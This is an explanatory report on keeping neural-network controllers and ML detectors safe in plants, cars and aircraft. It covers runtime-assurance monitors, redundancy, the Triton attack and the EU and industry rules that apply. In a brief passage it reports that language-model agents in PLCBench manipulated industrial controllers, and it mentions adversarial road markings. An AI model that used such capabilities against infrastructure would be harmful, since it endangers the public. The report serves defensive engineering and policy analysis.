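AI can save engineers time. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes LLM4PLC, a system that combines a language model with compilers and other checking tools. On a manufacturing testbed, it raised the share of control programs that passed their checks from 47% to 72% and cut engineers' work from hours to minutes.

Learned detectors can also make a plant safer by warning operators of trouble they might miss. Their benefit is hard to predict from a simulator. Blakely found that simulated detection rates did not carry over to a real plant.

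The benefits for maintenance are also uncertain. CISA and ASD's ACSC illustrate them with a fictional company that aims to use AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and so reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%.

A simple calculation shows why operators may still want such a model. Suppose a plant has ten pump failures a year, each costing $100,000, while replacing a pump in time costs $20,000. If a model predicts seven of the failures, the yearly cost falls from $1,000,000 to:

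7 × $20,000 + 3 × $100,000 = $440,000

The $560,000 saved would pay for 28 unnecessary replacements, so the model can be worth having even if it raises many false alarms. If an attacker suppressed all its warnings, a plant that had kept up its regular inspections would be no worse off than before it had the model.

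## How can a system stay safe when its learned part fails?

Engineers can keep a system safe by assuming that its learned component will sometimes be wrong, through a fault or an attack, and limiting the harm its mistakes can cause. A simpler controller can take over before an accident happens, or a mechanical device can prevent the accident whatever the software does. These protections work only if the fault or attack that makes the learned component fail doesn't make them fail too.

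### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance divides the work between two controllers and a monitor. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. A simple controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, serves only to bring the system to a safe state. The monitor examines each command from the complex controller and blocks any that could leave the simple controller too little time or room to prevent an accident.

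In the most common version, called Simplex, the monitor switches completely from one controller to the other. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule, here in simplified notation:

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in C_S, and u_b otherwise

u_des is the complex controller's command, u_b is the simple controller's command, and u_act is the command that reaches the machine. The safe set C_S contains the states from which the simple controller can still prevent an accident.

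The safe set is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time, so the monitor must act much earlier.

The monitor does not use the neural network's internals, so checking the monitor gets no harder as the network grows, unlike the proofs about collision-avoidance networks. Engineers can also retrain the network without checking the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

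### When must the tank's monitor switch?

Suppose a neural network controls the flow of water into a tank, and the level must never exceed 100 cm. With the inlet valve fully open, the level rises by 2 cm a second. The monitor checks the level every second, and the valve takes 4 seconds to close.

The level may be just below the switching point at one check, so the monitor reacts only at the next. The water can rise 2 cm in that second and another 8 cm while the valve closes:

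switching level = 100 − 2 × (1 + 4) = 90 cm

If the monitor reads 89.9 cm and leaves the network in control, the level may be 91.9 cm at the next check and 99.9 cm by the time the valve has closed. If the switching level were 91 cm, the same sequence could end at 100.9 cm.

This guarantee holds only while the numbers used to calculate it are correct. If the utility later fits a larger pump that raises the level by 3 cm a second, the water could reach almost 105 cm even with the monitor working as designed. Whoever changes the equipment therefore has to recalculate the switching level.

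### What the early switch costs

The network can no longer use the top 10 cm of the tank, a tenth of its depth. A valve that closes in one second would raise the switching level from 90 cm to 96 cm. Keeping the old valve but checking ten times a second would raise it only to 91.8 cm. However, closing a valve too quickly can cause a pressure surge that damages the pipes.

The monitor can also leave less of the tank unused by taking the network's command into account. The valve can still close in time from 92 cm, so the monitor can allow any command that keeps the next reading at or below that level. If the tank is filling at only 0.5 cm a second, the network can stay in control up to 91.5 cm.

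A safety filter goes further and changes the command as little as possible:

minimise ‖u_act − u_des‖, subject to the system staying in C_S

Near a safety limit, a filter might partly close a valve where Simplex would shut it completely. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested such a filter in a simulation where a neural network flew a modified F-16 towards another aircraft. The paper notes that a filter can perform better than a cautious backup controller on its own.

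Both designs have drawbacks. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out that filters can chatter, meaning they change the command back and forth very quickly. Simplex restricts the complex controller to the states for which engineers can prove that the backup works, and this region may be small. Jäger et al. enlarge it by preparing several backup controllers and choosing between them during operation. In their tests on mobile robot control, the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

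A simple backup may also be hard to find for some machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows the backup to be a neural network too, because the monitor checks its plans during operation. If a new plan fails the check, the system follows the last plan that passed. In a case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s despite sometimes giving unsafe commands.

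### Flight and driving tests

Runtime assurance has already saved a pilot. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system was monitoring a person, but the same arrangement works for a neural network.

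*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter that blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. Researchers tested it in flight in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test flight software. The filter passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the safety limits. This is strong evidence that the method works on a fast aircraft, but 14 tests are too few to show that failures are rare. If the tests were independent, a filter that failed 19% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

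*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines the safety of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. The plan required daylight, rehearsal in simulation and a safety pilot ready to take over. It also excluded any adversary, so a successful test would not have shown how the system copes with an attack.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) measured how much a monitor, called a safety shield, helps a learned drone controller. Without the shield, the controller completed 7 of 36 attempts at one mission, and 6 of 36 when the researchers repeated the test. With the shield, it completed 20 and 19, so it still failed almost half of its attempts, though a failed attempt was not necessarily a crash. The controller relied heavily on the shield, with one of the shield's rules active for an average of 12.9 seconds per mission across all missions.

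Taking control away from the network can also cause a failure. After an intervention, the network resumes control of the aircraft from a position that its own actions did not lead to. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) measured how many otherwise successful drone missions failed because a supervisor intervened to avoid a collision. In one set of tests, an ordinary network with a memory lost about 47% of these missions, while networks designed to cope with interruptions lost 24% to 38%. When the supervisor intervened more consistently, the best of these designs lost 24%, but another still lost 47%. Engineers therefore need to test the return of control as well as the takeover.

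On the road, *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates all the positions a vehicle could reach in the near future. A safety controller takes over if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position that another vehicle could reach. How early this happens depends on the brakes. A car at 20 metres per second that reacts in half a second and slows by 5 metres per second every second needs 50 metres to stop:

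20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 50 metres

On a wet road, where a vehicle slows by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs about 77 metres to stop. A monitor set for a dry road would switch 27 metres too late.

### Redundancy and common causes

A monitor that relies on a single sensor fails with that sensor, so engineers often install two. Suppose each sensor fails once in 1,000 cases. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million:

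0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

But if the second sensor fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, both fail together once in 10,000:

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Both sensors then fail together a hundred times more often, although neither has become less reliable. Engineers call the shared reason for such failures a common cause. Two level sensors may share a power supply, freeze on the same cold night or have the same mistake in their software. Two neural networks trained on the same images are likely to misjudge the same unusual scene.

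A third sensor of the same type helps little if the same cause disables all three. Sensors that work in different ways help more. A float switch and a pressure gauge can both detect a high water level, but dirt that jams the float won't usually affect the gauge.

A common cause of failure is the obvious target for an attacker. If both sensors send their readings through one network device, an intruder who controls that device can forge both, and the once-in-a-million figure no longer applies. Attacks that mislead a car's camera and LiDAR together exploit the same weakness.

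In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) studied machine-learning systems with millions of users and found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model let an invalid input through, later models received data they could not handle. The researchers expect that combining very different kinds of input makes an attack harder. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, and suggest that a system stop accepting inputs after several bad ones. A car can't do this while it is moving, but it could slow down instead.

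### What if the monitor's own sensor is wrong?

If the tank's level sensor reads 10 cm too low, the monitor switches when the real level is 100 cm, and the water may reach 110 cm. Engineers can allow for a known error by switching earlier, but no margin is large enough for a frozen or forged reading. Likewise, if a car's neural network fails to detect a pedestrian in the camera images, a monitor that gets its list of obstacles from that network will approve the command to keep driving.

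A designer who uses several independent sensors has to decide how many must report danger before the monitor switches. In the table, each sensor is assumed to miss one in 1,000 dangers and to give a false warning in one in 1,000 normal cases, independently of the other sensors.

| Sensors that must report danger | Danger missed | False switch | What an attacker can do with one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
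| One of two | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 | Force a switch |
| Two of two | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Hide a danger |
| Two of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | Neither, unless another sensor also fails |

One-of-two voting is the better choice if stopping is harmless, but not for a pump that supplies a hospital. With the common cause from the previous example, one-of-two and two-of-three voting would each miss at least 1 danger in 10,000.

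### Limits that software cannot override

Some protections need no sensor readings or commands. An overflow pipe carries water away when the level reaches its opening. In a tank with a base of 2 square metres, a rise of 2 cm a second adds 40 litres a second. A pipe that can carry this much prevents the tank from overflowing even if the network, the monitor and the valve all fail. The mechanical relief valve on a pipeline works similarly, but the pipeline doesn't need one if its pump is too small to burst the pipe.

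An intruder on the network can't change any of these. But a pipe can block and a relief valve can stick, so somebody has to inspect them. Each also deals with only one hazard, so an overflow pipe does nothing about water that contains too much chlorine.

### Separate safety controllers and Triton

Many plants with dangerous processes have a separate safety controller with its own sensors and valves. It does nothing in normal operation but shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. Because it is separate, a fault in the ordinary control system should not affect it.

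The attackers at the Saudi plant in 2017 targeted this last line of defence, safety controllers made by Schneider Electric, with malware later named Triton. They got into the computer that engineers used to program the controllers. Physical switches on the controllers could have blocked any reprogramming, but the plant had left them in the position that allowed changes.

These controllers contained three processors that did the same calculations and compared the results. This protects against a random fault in one processor, but not against a false program loaded into all three. The comparison still helped by accident, because the attackers made a mistake that caused a check between the processors to fail, and the resulting shutdown exposed them.

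Without that mistake, the plant might have seemed normal for months. Disabling a safety controller does not cause an accident unless the process also becomes dangerous. The attackers could have made it dangerous, or a pump could have failed by chance, and the controller might then not have shut the process down. Regular tests of a safety controller therefore need to check its program as well as whether its valves close.

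Triton is a reason to separate safety controllers more strictly, not to stop using them. A monitor for a neural network needs the same separation, because one intruder can change both if they run on the same computer and receive updates through the same connection. Few companies seem to plan for this. In Christopher (2025), *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a survey of 330 professionals by the training company SANS, only 23% said that their recovery planning included cyber risks in engineering safety assessments.

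### One-way data links

A one-way link lets data leave a plant but lets nothing in. A typical design has a light transmitter on the plant's end of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other, so no software setting can reverse the flow. This suits a model that runs outside the plant and predicts maintenance needs, because it has to receive readings but not send commands. The link also physically enforces the joint guidance's advice against a permanent connection back into the plant.

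The link doesn't stop malware brought in on a contractor's laptop, and the plant needs another way to receive software updates. Separation may also be difficult in old plants. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that operators cannot isolate some old systems from the rest of the network without serious problems.

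### When can people take over?

People can take over if they have enough time, instruments they can trust and controls that work without the failed system. In the tank example they would not have enough time, because the water rises from 90 to 100 cm in five seconds. In a large reservoir that rises by 2 cm an hour, the same 10 cm rise would give an operator five hours to drive there and close a valve by hand. The person can also fail, as the F-16 pilot did by losing consciousness.

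Running a plant by hand for days also takes a lot of staff. Suppose a utility has 30 pumping stations, and somebody must visit each one every two hours. If a visit takes 20 minutes including the drive, the utility needs five people on every shift:

30 × 20 / 120 = 5

With three shifts a day, that is 15 people, before any days off.

Few plants are confident that they could sustain manual operation for long. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report of 17 November 2026, cites a figure of 15% for organisations that could fully sustain it beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd attributes this figure to a SANS survey, which SANS (2026) presented on 10 November. The Coalition's report draws on four discussions with nearly 70 participants and calls for resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

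The original question was narrower than the summary suggests. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. The answers were:

- Fully capable: 15%
- Partially capable: 34%
- Did not know: 40%

This leaves at most 11% who said they could not, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of plants would fail. The largest group had no answer, probably because many had never tried. The answers are also opinions, and SANS and the survey's sponsors have an interest in the result. Hinton (2026) notes in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that SANS sells security training and that seven security vendors sponsored the survey.

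In an earlier SANS survey, from 2023, 56% of respondents said they had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during an incident. Such a plan may not keep a plant going for two days, so the figure doesn't show that plants have become worse at running this way.

Two days may not be long enough. Hinton reports that in the 2026 survey, 31% of ransomware incidents put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months.

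Senior managers were more optimistic than practitioners. All the managers who answered a separate SANS survey expected production to continue if attackers took over the whole office network, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The comparison is rough because the managers answered a different question and SANS did not say how many responded. According to Zorz, the managers said that plant managers and front-line staff, who would have to run the plant by hand, were required at only 58% of their exercises, compared with 83% for office IT security.

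A plant can test these opinions by running part of the process by hand for a full shift, with the automatic controls ready to take over again. The exercise would show how many people the work needs and which valves no longer turn. It should exclude the most experienced operators, since 68% of the practitioners said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

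## What do regulators and standards require?

Separate monitors, independent sensors and practice in manual control all cost money, so it matters whether a rule requires them. Three kinds of rules can apply to the same product. Functional safety standards mostly cover random faults and design errors, security rules cover deliberate attacks, and newer rules cover learned components. Many of the newer rules are still drafts or do not apply yet.

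Safety and security rules call for different evidence. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. At SIL 2, an emergency shutdown may fail in no more than 1 in 100 of the cases where the plant needs it. If it works in 299 independent tests in a row, engineers can be about 95% confident that it meets this limit:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

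This calculation assumes that real emergencies resemble the tests. An attacker who finds one input that defeats the shutdown can use it every time, so the failure rate in tests is a poor guide to the risk from attacks. Security standards instead call for an assessment of who might attack, what they could reach and how hard an attack would be.

Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Manufacturers often follow them anyway, because this is usually the easiest way to convince an authority that a product complies with the law.

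### An airliner that looks for the runway

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell an airliner with a neural network that finds the runway in camera images and helps the pilots land. Safety rules require the manufacturer to work out what could happen if the network got the runway's position wrong. The worse the possible outcome, the stronger the evidence the manufacturer needs about how the software was designed and tested.

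The usual methods don't fit neural networks well. SAE International, a standards organisation, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee on this problem in 2019. The committee's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International), examines why engineers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI.

The committee has responded by drafting a new standard for developing learned components, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Publication alone would not make the standard binding. A manufacturer can use it to get approval only if the aviation authority accepts it, and otherwise has to agree on its own method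 with the authority.

Binding EU airworthiness security rules already require the manufacturer to identify how somebody could interfere with the aircraft electronically, for example by loading altered neural network weights from a maintenance laptop. The manufacturer then has to show that its protections work and tell airlines how to maintain them. Separate rules, known as Part-IS, require aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect safety. They have applied to manufacturers since October 2025 and to airlines and air traffic control since February 2026.

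EASA's rules for the learned part are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the EU AI Act's requirements. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the specifications cover AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). The runway network would probably fall into one of these levels. EASA's earlier guidance suggests that the network's manufacturer would have to show the conditions in which it may operate, training data that represent those conditions, and reliable performance on new images.

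The 2025 proposal is a general framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not yet list the second proposal at the end of May 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described EASA as still moving towards such requirements.

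EASA (2026) has also published draft guidance on more independent systems (Level 3), whose human user may be elsewhere or absent. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The comment period ended on 12 August.

### A car that keeps its lane

In the EU and many countries outside it, an authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of this approval. It has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It does not apply in the US, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

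Regulation 155 requires a carmaker whose lane-keeping system uses a neural network to provide evidence about both the company and the car. The company needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, that it can manage cyber risks throughout a car's life. For the car, it must assess the risks, protect against them, test the protections and include measures to detect attacks. It also has to report the results of its monitoring to the authority at least once a year.

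ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard, describes how to assess a vehicle's cybersecurity risks. Engineers list what an attacker might want to change, such as a steering command on the CAN bus. They trace the possible routes to each target, rate the harm and difficulty of each attack, and decide what to do about the risk. Carmakers commonly use the results as evidence that they comply with Regulation 155.

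The main safety standards for cars are voluntary too. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken steering sensor, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera mistaking a line of tar for a lane marking.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for learned components. Under this guidance, the carmaker sets safety requirements for the network, shows that the training data cover conditions such as rain and worn road markings, and explains what the car does when the network is wrong. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

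### A detector that can stop a pump

A water utility might buy a machine-learning detector that stops a pump when its readings indicate danger. If the utility relies on it to prevent harm, the detector performs a safety function, and IEC 61508 is the natural standard to use. Compliance is difficult for a neural network because the standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above.

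ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, considers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function.
- Conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI.
- AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

The supplier could avoid much of the difficulty by choosing the second arrangement, in which the detector only warns the operators and a simple temperature switch stops the pump. The supplier would then need to prove that the switch is reliable, which is much easier than proving that the network is.

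TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC is developing a more detailed series, TS 22440, which also considers in general terms how security threats can affect safety. Comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

The IEC 62443 security standards call for dividing a plant into zones and controlling the connections between them. The supplier has to show that it developed the detector securely and can provide updates, while the utility decides how much protection each zone needs. The standards define four security levels based on the attacker's means. Level 2 is meant to stop deliberate attacks by people with general skills, and level 3 attacks by people who know industrial equipment.

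AI makes this distinction less reliable. In PLCBench, language-model agents manipulated industrial controllers without knowing the control programs in advance. A utility that chose level 2 because few attackers understand its equipment should therefore reconsider.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile and the nine agencies' joint guidance on AI in operational technology are also voluntary. The table covers the main rules for the three products in the EU.

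| Product | Binding | Voluntary | Draft or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Airworthiness security rules, Part-IS | Existing SAE and EUROCAE standards | EASA's AI specifications; ARP6983/ED-324, when last open for comment |
| Car | UN Regulation 155 | ISO/SAE 21434, ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | AI Act requirements for vehicle law |
| Pump detector | AI Act duties from December 2027, if it counts as high-risk | IEC 61508, IEC 62443, TR 5469 | TS 22440, guidelines on the AI Act |

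### How far does the EU AI Act apply?

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk systems. Their suppliers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

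A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component, either of a product that needs an independent check under EU product law or in the operation of critical infrastructure. A safety component is a part that is meant to protect people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat lane assistance as a safety component if a malfunction could steer the car into a collision, even if the carmaker offers it for comfort.

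This classification has little direct effect on cars and aircraft, however, because most of the Act does not apply to products in these sectors, which have their own safety laws. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, lists the vehicle and aviation laws that it amends.

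The 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly but sets a deadline. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, and the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

| Where the safety component is used | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or management of road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as lifts and pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
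| Machinery | Through machinery law, by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through vehicle and aviation law, with no fixed deadline |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, explains that for infrastructure, the operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU law. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at its neighbour. This seems hard to justify for the neighbour's customers, although a failure there may affect fewer people. *Recital 55* of the Act gives danger to life and health "at large scale" as a reason for covering infrastructure.

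### Detectors that nobody has to assess

Regulation 155 requires cars to have measures that detect attacks, and IEC 62443 calls for continuous monitoring of plants. But neither sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of false alarms. A carmaker could install a detector that misses half of all attack messages, as CANShield did on the ROAD dataset, and the authority would have to judge whether that was good enough.

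Safety rules may not fill this gap, because safety engineers often have no reason to assess a detector that only sends warnings. The AI Act could have done so for infrastructure, but its recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives these examples:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
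| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on, for example, shutdowns | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Watches a grid's communication networks for intruders | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, where errors could affect stability | No |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart, because an operator who checks an anomaly may then decide to shut something down. The water utility's pump model would also be hard to classify. Its residual can indicate either an intruder or a worn impeller, so it is not used solely for cybersecurity, even if the supplier sells it as a security product.

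The European Commission notes in the same draft guidelines that the exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. Under product law, a cybersecurity component in a lift could therefore count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

The 2026 amendment may narrow the exclusion for infrastructure too. Under a new paragraph, AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. The exclusion is only in a recital, which helps to interpret the law but doesn't override its articles. The Commission published its draft before this paragraph became law, so suppliers of detectors should not rely on the examples alone.

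### When an update undoes an approval

An authority approves a particular version of a product. Retraining a neural network changes its weights, so tests or proofs of the old version may not hold for the new one. Security staff, however, want to fix a weakness before somebody exploits it.

Suppose researchers find a road marking that makes a lane-keeping system steer the wrong way, and the carmaker retrains the network to ignore it. Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, the carmaker must check whether the update affects anything the authority approved. The update is likely to affect steering, so the carmaker may need an extension of the approval before sending it out. In aviation, EASA must similarly approve major changes to an aircraft's design.

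The delay protects drivers from a hurried update that fixes one marking but makes the car misread others. It also leaves the known weakness unfixed for longer. The carmaker can sometimes avoid both risks by disabling lane-keeping until the new version is ready, but an aircraft or plant may not be able to operate without the affected function.

The AI Act's exemption for older systems might lead suppliers to delay improving detectors that have become less accurate. A supplier that has sold one unit of a detector before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. If it significantly changes the design, it loses the exemption and needs new evidence for the improved version. In explaining the exemption in the amendment, the European Union does not specify whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant change.

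For systems that do have to comply, the Act lets a supplier describe planned changes in its first assessment and make them later without a new one. This could work for monthly retraining within fixed limits, but not for a fix for an attack that nobody expected.

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (May 2026) proposes that aviation assess safety continuously throughout a system's life, but this method is not an accepted route to approval. Another option is runtime assurance, in which the authority approves the monitor and the backup controller, and the manufacturer can then retrain the network more freely. The authority would first have to agree that the aircraft stays safe whatever the network does.

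### Attacks outside the safety case

A safety case is the manufacturer's argument, with evidence, that its product is safe enough. It can leave out some attacks, such as a misleading marking put on the road to fool a car's camera. ISO 26262 deals with faults, but nothing in the car is broken during this attack. ISO 21448 covers a camera's mistakes but excludes cybersecurity threats. The security team may also miss the attack if it concentrates on intruders in the car's electronics, because this attacker never touches the electronics.

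Regulation 155 partly covers such attacks. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. Carmakers also have to consider relevant risks that are not on the list. But the countermeasure listed for sensor manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not protect against paint on a public road.

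The security standards that aircraft manufacturers use have a similar boundary, covering forged data but excluding physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming. A false satellite position is therefore a security matter, while safety engineers handle a jammed signal and can treat it like a broken receiver. This works when one aircraft loses its position by chance, but less well when a jammer affects every aircraft in the area, because controllers then have to guide all of them at once.

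Standards addressing attacks on learned components in aircraft are at an early stage. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the end of 2026 as the target for a report on the information security of AI-based systems.

Manufacturers can close part of this gap without waiting for new standards. The safety team can start from the harm, such as the car leaving its lane, and ask what would prevent it if the network were wrong for any reason. The security team can then check whether an attacker could also defeat that protection.

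### Do the rules lag behind?

Ståhl and Romani (2026), two European trade union officials, argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the rules leave workers unprotected. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so its emergency brake never engages. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act would have required such records, but the 2026 amendment removed machinery from its direct scope, and the replacement rules may not apply until August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

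Before then, from January 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an independent check of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers may dispute whether that term covers a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory. If it doesn't, the forklift's brake could go without this check too.

The opposing view is that strict approval already keeps unproven AI out of critical functions. A manufacturer that cannot show how a neural network meets the safety requirements doesn't get its aircraft approved, even if there is no special rule for AI. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) see promising uses for machine learning, such as perception in poor visibility, but also obstacles the industry must overcome before using it in safety-critical systems. On this view,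 the lack of AI standards delays useful products more than it endangers passengers.

This argument is convincing for aircraft, and for plants whose emergency shutdowns follow IEC 61508. It is weaker for cars, where systems that steer and brake already use neural networks to interpret the road, and posters can fool these networks. It hardly applies to AI that needs no approval, such as a language-model assistant that drafts a plant's work orders.
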